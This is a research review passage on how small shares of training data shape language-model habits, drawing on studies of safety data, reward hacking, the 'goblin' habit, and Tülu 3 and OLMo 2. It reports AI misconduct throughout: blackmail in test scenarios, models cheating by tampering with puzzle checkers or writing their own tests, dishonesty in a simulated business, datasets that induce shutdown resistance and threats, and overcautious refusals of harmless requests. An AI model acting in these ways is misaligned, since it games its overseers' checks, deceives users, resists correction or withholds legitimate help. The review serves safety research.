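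Reinforcement learning doesn't always erase such effects. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic's models on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI systems that live up to those values. The mixture lowered the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%, and they report that such gains persisted through reinforcement learning.

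Fiction helped here, although it had worked poorly in the smaller models. Stories totalling 14 million tokens reduced misbehaviour in agent tests, even though they weren't specifically about blackmail or similar temptations. The content of the documents may therefore partly explain the difference in results. Anthropic's constitution documents described the character of the model being trained, whereas OpenAI's documents described the choices of various fictional systems. But the companies also used different models and training procedures, so comparing their results can't isolate the cause.

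### Examples that give reasons

Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 30 million tokens of transcripts that all showed the assistant resisting temptations much like those used in testing. This lowered the average rate of misbehaviour on three agent tests from 22% to only 15%. When the answers also discussed the assistant's values, the rate fell to about 3%. Increasing this second set to about 85 million tokens lowered the rate to about 1%.

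Just 3 million tokens of a different kind of conversation, in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, had the same effect. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, as the rate rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

Of the models in that comparison, the one trained on the advice also did best on a broad automated test of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios close to the blackmail test and almost never resorted to blackmail there, but it still misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in situations far from its training.

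### When a few examples point the other way

Baines and colleagues used their crew-assignment task to test how easily later data can override what a model learned in midtraining. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments that were consistent with both the charter and the profit motive. When the two conflicted in the test, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

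Replacing 164 of the 8,192 assignments with ones that favoured profit over the charter reduced this to 13%. The reverse experiment produced a smaller but still large shift. After midtraining on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers, the model picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time, and 164 assignments that favoured the charter reduced that rate to 46%.

The contrary assignments made up only 2% of the fine-tuning data, but they were the only fine-tuning examples that showed which motive should take priority. The other 98% fitted both motives, so they didn't counteract the contrary assignments. The within-context share of the contrary assignments, meaning their share of the fine-tuning examples that could distinguish the motives, was therefore 100%.

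The midtraining documents opposed the 164 assignments and contained far more text. But the assignments came later and had the same format as the test, and Baines and colleagues did not separate the effects of these two advantages. With 1 million to 1 billion tokens of midtraining, the mix of fine-tuning examples generally influenced the models' choices more than the amount of midtraining did.

Questions about the charter didn't reveal the change. The model trained on the contrary assignments answered them correctly, and expressed support for the charter, about as often as the other model did. A developer who asked both models about their values would therefore have had little reason to prefer one.

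Rules that the fine-tuning data never demonstrated were hard to teach, even without contrary examples. In another experiment, every fine-tuning example favoured the charter, but the examples demonstrated only five of its seven clauses. The models learned those five with or without the charter documents. The documents helped GLM-4.5-Air most on the other two, raising its compliance from 19% to 53%. A model with 27 billion parameters improved only from 26% to 37%.

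Baines and colleagues replaced the documents that showed these two clauses in use with general descriptions, and the gain on the clauses shrank. The gain therefore depended partly on demonstrations in the midtraining data.

These results come mostly from single training runs on an artificial task. The two rules may not have been equally easy to learn, since choosing the cheapest crew is simpler than applying a seven-clause charter. Real safety principles may also have more support in ordinary text than an invented shipping charter does.

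### How many refusals are enough

Models seem to need far fewer examples to learn to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned early open models on 20,000 general instructions and between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests, mostly answered with refusals. Harmful answers began to decline with 100 safety examples, about 0.5% of the data, and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, with no clear loss of general ability. The number of general instructions stayed fixed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of safety examples from the effect of their share of the data.

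Adding more safety examples made the models too cautious. Bianchi and colleagues tested them on 50 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about killing weeds. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of the data, gave overcautious answers to more than half of these prompts.

The format of the safety examples also mattered. Models trained on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, complied with harmful commands, such as an order to write a guide to burglary, more often than models trained on commands. Whether a model refused thus depended partly on how the request was phrased.

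The number of safety examples alone doesn't determine how much a model refuses. Ordinary instructions about recipes or essays don't contradict a habit of refusing any sentence that contains "kill". In support of this explanation, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that models refused many harmless requests after training on harmful requests mixed with general instructions. Replacing the general instructions with harmless requests that shared features with the harmful ones reduced these refusals and gave a better balance between safety and helpfulness. Clarke and colleagues also found that close contrasts were needed when they taught models to respond to a trigger.

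### Safety data during pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested much larger amounts of safety data in models with 1.7 billion parameters. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the dangers, producing about 100 billion tokens. They also turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refused a request, and then into educational texts about why the request was wrong.

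After pretraining, all the models received the same instruction training, which included refusals, and nearly all of them then refused harmful requests. The differences emerged when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary mathematics problems. The models then complied with harmful requests at these rates:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
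| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |

Removing harmful text made the models slightly less safe, while explaining it made them safer. Similarly, good documents worked better than filtering in the experiments with AI dilemmas. The table doesn't show what refusals or moral education would achieve alone, because each row after the second adds new material to the one before. A further method brought the rate down to about 8% by marking harmful text with a special tag during pretraining and later steering answers away from wording likely to carry the tag.

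Adding the same tags only during instruction training was much less effective. After fine-tuning on mathematics, a model trained this way still answered about 30% of harmful requests. Safety data in pretraining may therefore produce behavior that later training changes less, though these models are very small by current standards.

Maini and colleagues tested for overcaution with 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects and found no increase in refusals, although they mention a modest loss of helpfulness. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives two examples of unnecessary refusals by their released model, which declined to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style and to design an advertisement for nappies. Two examples can't establish how often this happens, but a test limited to sensitive subjects would not include either request.

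The best time to introduce such data depends on how the developer uses the model. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same kinds of data and a total of 600 billion tokens. They began adding safety data at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%, and gave one model none. Until the safety data began, the models trained only on text already rated safe.

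With ordinary text generation, starting to add safety data after 20% or 60% of training generally gave the safest models. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% was best. For the method that relies on warning tags, starting from the beginning worked best, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the tags meant.

A later start also means less safety data, so the experiment changes both the timing and the amount. But if only the amount mattered, the model with safety data from the start should have been the safest in every test. Its weaker results with ordinary generation suggest that timing has its own effect. Sam and colleagues propose that what a model learns about safety lasts longer if it already has a basic grasp of language and the world, but they did not test this explanation.

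With ordinary generation, introducing safety data at the beginning or after 20% of training slightly increased the rate at which the models helped with harmless requests, so earlier safety data did not make them more overcautious. With the tag-based method, an early start led to somewhat more refusals, but the remaining answers were more often helpful.

### Protecting behaviour outside the safety data

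A developer may need to train a model on data that could have bad side effects, with only a small set of good examples to prevent them. In *Selective Generalization* (2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which served as a controlled substitute for a useful skill with unwanted side effects. They wanted the model to learn the bad advice but behave well on every other subject, so they added about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

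Simply mixing in the 300 safety examples didn't help, and general behaviour became slightly worse. Giving them much more weight in the loss improved general behaviour, but the model then learned less of the medical task. A more varied set of safety examples worked better, so the problem was partly the original set's narrow coverage.

A different use of the same examples was more effective. Instead of training the model to reproduce the good answers, Azarbal and colleagues penalised it for moving away from the original model's predictions on them:

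total loss = loss on the new task + β × difference from the original model's predictions on the good examples

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The difference is measured by the *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next token. Ordinary training rewards only the token that actually comes next, so the penalty may extract more information from each example. However, it reduced but did not eliminate the conflict between learning the task and preserving good behaviour.

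Protection also depended on the subject of the good examples. In a second experiment, a small model learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some training conversations, the user proposed an answer and the assistant confirmed it. The proposed answers were always correct, so no example showed the assistant agreeing with a mistaken user. After training, however, the model more often confirmed *wrong* answers that it could have corrected, most of all in mathematics but also on capital cities and medical advice.

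Only examples in which the assistant corrected users on divisor problems prevented false agreement about divisors; corrections about capital cities did not. The results varied considerably between training runs, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain.

Azarbal and colleagues showed this limit more clearly with an artificial task. They taught a model to name a colour based on a point's position and an accompanying word. They then trained it to reverse the colours for words about positive emotions, such as "happy", and it lost the original rule for every other category too. Adding examples with a single word from another category restored the rule for that word but usually for little else.

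With five words from one category, the model often recovered the original rule in other categories as well. The exception was words for negative emotions, such as "sad", which are the closest in meaning to the words with reversed colours. The model recovered the rule for these words only slowly, even with more examples from that category.

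## Habits of released models traced to small parts of their training

One investigation traced an odd habit in a released model to reinforcement learning, where a rare behaviour grows differently than in supervised fine-tuning.

### How a small bonus compounds

Suppose a fraction m of a model's answers show some behaviour, and the scorer adds a bonus b to the reward for those answers. *Policy gradient* methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, change the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its *advantage*, which is its reward minus the average reward. The bonus raises the average by mb, so an answer with the behaviour has an advantage of (1 − m)b, and an answer without it has −mb.

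Per unit of advantage, the pushes on the behaviour's log-odds are the same as under the log loss: up by 1 − m for an answer with the behaviour, down by m for one without it. Weighting each kind of answer by its frequency gives

average push = m × (1 − m)b × (1 − m) + (1 − m) × (−mb) × (−m) = m(1 − m)b

For a rare behaviour, the push is about mb, its frequency times its bonus. In supervised fine-tuning, an example of the behaviour pushes the log-odds up by nearly 1 even if the model almost never shows it. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce the example itself, so growth starts slowly. But each push raises m, which makes the next push larger. With a learning rate of 1 and a bonus of 0.1, a behaviour that starts at 0.1% of answers grows as follows:

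| Share of answers with the behaviour | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 5,000 |
| 1% | 9,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 |
| 50% | 10,130 |
| 90% | 10,260 |

The behaviour stays below 1% for 9,000 steps and then takes over in just over 1,200. Halving the bonus doubles every figure in the table, and if the behaviour starts at 0.01%, the takeover takes about ten times as long. The calculation leaves out noise, competing rewards and any penalty for moving away from the earlier model.

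Many training runs also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group of answers, as Deng, Bie and Ponomareva did in *SimHack* (2026). If one answer in a group of 16 gets a bonus for showing the behaviour and the other 15 get identical rewards, its scaled advantage is √15, or about 3.9, whatever the size of the bonus. In a group of 64 it is √63, or about 7.9. A tiny bonus therefore has a large effect when the rewards are otherwise equal.

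Deng and colleagues ran reinforcement learning 325 times on programming problems with a loophole, such as one that let the model write the tests for its own solution. They recorded when at least half of the answers exploited the loophole. Sampling more answers per problem could make this happen sooner, as the calculation suggests. The starting rate of cheating did not reliably predict the timing, and some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach that level. One likely reason is that cheating earned the same reward as a correct solution, so it had an advantage only where the model's honest attempts often failed. Cheating on one problem could also make the model cheat more on others.

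A few demonstrations can give a model a rare habit that reinforcement learning then makes common. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models on 15,599 solutions to arithmetic puzzles. About 1.2% of the solutions, fewer than 200, cheated by tampering with the puzzle or the program that checked it. The fine-tuned models hardly ever cheated at first, but several began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96.3% of puzzles. The same reinforcement learning had not taught it to cheat without the demonstrations. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever cheated, even after training on the demonstrations.

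Smaller models needed more cheating in their training data before they picked it up. With training sets of 2,000 solutions, they started cheating later in training when 5% of the solutions cheated than when 10% or 20% did. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the share matters for such models, in contrast to what Souly and colleagues found for planted documents. But the number of cheating solutions also rose with the share, from 100 to 400, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The remaining solutions were honest ones to the same kind of puzzle, and the share should matter most in that situation.

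### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-known case of a reward producing a strange habit. After the company launched GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more often, usually in metaphors. The increase did not look alarming at first, but it grew with GPT-5.4, and the company investigated again.

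ChatGPT users could choose a personality called Nerdy, which included instructions for the model to be playful and avoid taking itself too seriously. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so on average they used the word about 78 times as often as other responses.

The personality's instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI compared reinforcement learning answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with these words higher. Nobody had intended to reward the words, but they presumably appeared in some of the playful answers that received high scores, and training then made them more common.

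The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it. For example, a tenfold rise could take the rate from 1% to 10% under the Nerdy prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% elsewhere. One would expect equal proportions if training had raised the log-odds of creature words by the same amount everywhere.

The habit spread more widely than one would expect if a behaviour simply followed its share within each context. The training method may explain the difference. Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary answers without goblins would reduce the habit outside the Nerdy setting. A reward that does not depend on goblins would not, because it gives answers with and without them the same advantage on average.

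OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse some of a model's answers as fine-tuning data, so a habit strengthened by reinforcement learning can reappear in the examples used for fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other overused creatures. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

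The evidence for the steps in this account is uneven:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | Measured in the audited datasets |
| This reward made the model use them more | Inferred from the reward's preference and the rise during training |
| The habit spread from Nerdy prompts to others | Inferred from the parallel rise |
| Reused answers carried it into GPT-5.5 | Examples found in the data, but their effect inferred |

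OpenAI reports no experiment in which it trained the same model without the reward. Mentions of goblins fell when the company retired the personality in March 2026, but this also removed the prompt that brought out the habit, so the fall is little evidence of what caused the habit. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding product, to limit mentions of goblins.

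The 2.5% is a share of the answers that users received, and OpenAI does not state what share of training used the Nerdy reward, so the case provides little evidence about how small a signal can be and still shape a model. The explanation is still plausible, because the reward consistently favours a rare word, as the policy-gradient calculation requires.

Another verbal habit has better experimental support. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a language model acted as a judge, scoring science answers against a rubric, or list of requirements. One model first learned from answers that a teacher had written to satisfy the rubric. During reinforcement learning, it increasingly assured the reader that its answers were correct or met the requirements. After 600 steps, such phrases appeared in 75.2% of its answers, compared with 1.7% for a model that had started from a different kind of training. When the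 judge was told to give no credit for these assurances, the first model's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other's barely changed. Whether this kind of reward amplifies a habit can thus depend on the model's earlier training.

### Small clusters in Tülu 3's training data

Outsiders can check a claim that traces a model's habit to its training data only if that data is public. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built from Meta's Llama 3.1 and released with all its data. They started from answers that were plainly wrong for the situation. For each one, their software searched for training answers with similar features, then counted which features were common in the prompts for those answers.

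Tülu 3 sometimes claims that other companies' language models also come from Ai2. Only 220 of its about 940,000 fine-tuning prompts (0.02%) deal with the model's identity, but presumably almost every training question about who made a model has the same answer. Those few prompts could be enough to create the habit if a behaviour's strength depends on how common it is in the relevant context, rather than in the training data as a whole.

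Murray and colleagues did not retrain the model without these 220 prompts, but the prompts are very likely the cause, because a model built on Llama is unlikely to have learned to credit Ai2 anywhere else. It is unknown whether 20 prompts would have been enough, or how many questions about other companies' models it would take to stop the false claims.

They did run such experiments on a second habit. Tülu 3's data includes about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to disagree with users when appropriate. In about 250 of these, the user asks when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the assistant corrects the mistake. After training, the model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, even though he did. The examples had taught it to associate the form of the question with a denial.

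Murray and colleagues trained models on different numbers of these corrections and of correctly answered questions about true inventions. Removing corrections made the models deny true facts less often, and so did adding questions about true inventions. In every case, the models still rejected more than 90% of false inventions, as intended.

These 250 examples make up less than 0.03% of the fine-tuning data, which makes this the clearest demonstration that a very small part of a real training set can cause a specific bad habit. However, the other examples also contributed, since removing all 11,000 prompts about disagreement lowered the background rate at which the models contradicted users. The 250 examples may have had such a strong effect partly because thousands of others trained a related behavior.

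Some of Tülu 3's other habits come from larger parts of its training data. It often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples contain this pattern, and the phrase follows 93% of prompts with the two-part layout. Murray and colleagues found that the model never used the phrase if they deleted it from the training answers, and that its frequency depended on the mixture when they combined answers with and without it. This supports the idea that a model reproduces how often a behaviour occurs in a given context, but the signal made up more than a tenth of the data, so it was not rare.

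The context that triggers a habit can also be an accident of formatting. One mathematics dataset makes up 6.8% of Tülu 3's fine-tuning mixture. In that dataset, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets, and 65% of the answers use an algebra software package that Tülu 3 can't run. Adding LaTeX to ordinary problems made the model use the package 50% more often. It then invented the package's output, and its accuracy fell.

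Preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some of these habits and weakened others, with no pattern that Murray and colleagues could predict, but generally did not remove them. The habits they compared across model sizes were present in all three versions of Tülu 3, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

Extra text in the prompt did make the false denials about inventions less frequent. Even ten examples of the assistant denying things made Tülu 3 deny true inventions less often than it did with no examples. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the habit for short, isolated questions, and that any longer conversation looked less like its training data. Users would therefore see fewer false denials in a long conversation than testers who ask one question at a time.

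### Preference data that rewarded compliance

The habits in Tülu 3 are mostly a nuisance. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examines a more serious case in OLMo 2, another open model from Ai2. After supervised fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter version refused certain harmful requests. After preference training, it complied with many of them if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words, but still refused them without the instruction.

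The preference data contains about 378,000 pairs of answers. To find the pairs responsible, Goodfire measured how the model's internal activity differs between complying with these requests and refusing them. It then ranked all the pairs by how closely the difference between the preferred and rejected answers matched this pattern. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with an offensive or harmful request and the rejected one refused.

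Goodfire removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeated the preference training from the same starting point. The resulting model gave harmful answers 63% less often than one retrained on all the data. Its scores in mathematics and instruction following did not fall, and it did not refuse more harmless requests.

Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the flagged pairs worked better than deleting the pairs, with a 78% reduction, though mathematics scores dropped slightly. This makes sense because swapping trains the model toward refusal, while deletion only removes training toward compliance. Engels and Nanda similarly found that replacing answers could remove a trait when deleting the examples did not.

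Twenty models wrote the answers in OLMo 2's preference data. Omitting the data from the four most problematic models reduced the behaviour by 84%, more than either method based on individual pairs did, so the source of an example was a useful clue to its effect.

These experiments are strong evidence of the cause, but the data involved was not a very small share. The model had also learned from conflicting examples, since the preferred answer in the lowest-ranked pairs was a refusal. Many of the 30,000 ranked pairs probably had little effect, and the influential ones could be far fewer. Goodfire tried smaller removals, but its method did not always do best in them. At the smallest size, a gradient-based method and a language model judging the answers' toxicity both found more effective sets to remove.

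### From cheating to wider misconduct

In a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, models became misaligned as a result of learning to cheat on coding tasks from Claude's production training. This makes the study closer to the training of a real product than most experiments in this field, but the signal was not rare. The researchers first gave the model information about ways to cheat, then concentrated the reinforcement learning on tasks they knew were exploitable. Their results do not establish that a handful of faulty tasks among thousands of sound ones would have the same effect.

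*Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a follow-up experiment, tried to break the link between cheating and other misconduct by training models on synthetic documents meant to convince them that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The models expressed more approval of reward hacking afterwards, but they also learned it faster, with nearly every run cheating after 10 to 15 steps of reinforcement learning, and they became significantly more misaligned as cheating increased.

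Claude Opus 4.7 is a less controlled example. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7 was trained in business skills and in dealing with hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out of Opus 4.8. In a simulated vending-machine business, Opus 4.8 did not show the same misconduct, but it was easier to cheat and worse at negotiating. At the highest effort setting, its final balance was $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7.

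Anthropic does not give the size of the business training or explain how it identified the cause. Comparing the two models can't show that this training caused the dishonesty, because they may differ in many other ways. Still, the case matters for safety because the data was meant to teach a useful skill and the dishonesty was a side effect.

The same document describes a possible problem that Anthropic found before users could notice it, by using automated tools to review several hundred thousand transcripts from Opus 4.8's reinforcement learning. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. This was more common than Anthropic had informally observed in earlier models, but it did not lead to more unwanted behaviour in tests. Even a rate of 0.1% deserves attention because, by the policy-gradient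 calculation, such reasoning could stay rare for most of a training run and then spread quickly if it earns even slightly higher rewards.

### How much after-the-fact tracing can prove

The cases differ in both the size of the suspected cause and the quality of the test:

| Habit | Suspected source | Share of that training stage | Result of retraining without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins in GPT models | Reward for one personality | Not published | None reported |
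| Tülu 3 credits Ai2 with other models | 220 prompts | 0.02% | Not tested |
| Tülu 3 denies true inventions | About 250 examples | 0.03% | Habit weaker |
| Tülu 3 hopes its answer is correct | Over 100,000 examples | Over 10% | Habit gone |
| OLMo 2 complies with harmful requests | 30,000 preference pairs | 8% | Habit 63% weaker |
| Opus 4.7 is dishonest in business | Business-skills training | Not published | Successor model improved |

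Of these habits, only the denial of true inventions was both traced to a share of training data far below 1% and tested by retraining. In that case, Murray and colleagues repeated only the supervised fine-tuning, not the later stages.

These cases are also a biased sample. People noticed the goblins because the word is unusual and easy to count. A reward that made a model slightly more flattering, or slightly less willing to mention its own mistakes, could affect far more answers without anyone complaining. Deliberate searches help, but they are also limited to what the searcher describes. Murray and colleagues' search tool, for example, needs a written definition of the failure, such as contradicting a user who is right.

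Small clusters that have no noticeable effect on a model are even harder to find. A dataset of 940,000 examples may contain thousands of groups of about 200 similar ones, and nobody has counted how many of these groups produce an unwanted habit. Tracing a habit back to 220 examples proves that so few can be enough in some conditions, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

Tracing methods can also suggest a cause where there isn't one. The software that Murray and colleagues used returns the prompt feature that occurs most often among similar training examples, so it will return a feature even when none caused the habit. The match is more convincing when the habit includes a distinctive detail, such as the name Ai2. A general tendency to flatter or refuse will have many plausible sources in a large dataset, and others in pretraining text that the search does not cover.

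Outsiders can't search a closed model's training data for the source of a habit. Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 simple questions about sums and repeated each wording 20 times. The model always answered "no" to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" The pattern resembles Tülu 3's false denials. A cluster of corrections in the training data could explain it, but only Anthropic has the data to check.

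Retraining is the best way to resolve these doubts, but it is expensive for a large model. Developers can instead repeat just one stage, as Goodfire did, or train a smaller model on the same data. With either approach, the result may not carry over to the full training procedure, because later training can change habits unpredictably, as it did in Tülu 3.

### Predicting side effects by reading the data

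In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts can find a harmful cluster before training by reading the dataset. They used automated searches to produce 6,575 small datasets, most with about 150 prompts and answers. Each made a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or writing as if it lived in the 19th century.

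Many of the datasets look ordinary. One contains answers to everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model fine-tuned on it apologizes repeatedly when criticized. The search used a small Qwen model, but 72% of the datasets also worked on all five other models in the study.

Ye and colleagues gave 64 of these datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked them to predict which one of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. After excluding people who failed an attention check, they had 168 predictions from 21 researchers. Many datasets caused several of the behaviours, so random guessing would have been right half the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier language model, was right 86% of the time.

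The model's lead is less impressive than it looks, because when it missed the behaviour a dataset was designed to cause, it usually answered "resistance to shutdown", which 67% of the datasets in the test did cause. When only the intended behaviour counts as correct, the model still did much better than the researchers, with 57% of its answers right compared with 21% of theirs and 12.5% for guessing.

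These results may make auditing look harder than it normally is, since the search favoured datasets whose effects are difficult to predict. Many of the effects are also modest. Some did not reappear when Ye and colleagues trained a model on the same data again, so an auditor who failed to predict those may not have missed much. On the other hand, the researchers knew that each dataset had a side effect and had a list of possible answers, two advantages that a developer checking real data lacks.

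Auditors may do better with tools that examine more than the text of the training data. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) proposes using a model's internal representations of the data to predict unintended behaviours before training. Goodfire's ranking also relies on internal activity, though Goodfire already knew which behaviour it was looking for.

The effect of suspicious examples is also harder for both people and tools to predict when those examples are a small part of a larger mixture. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned models on each dataset alone, while a real developer would combine it with many others. As with Clarke and colleagues' number lists, a correct prediction for 150 examples alone might be wrong for the same 150 among a million others.
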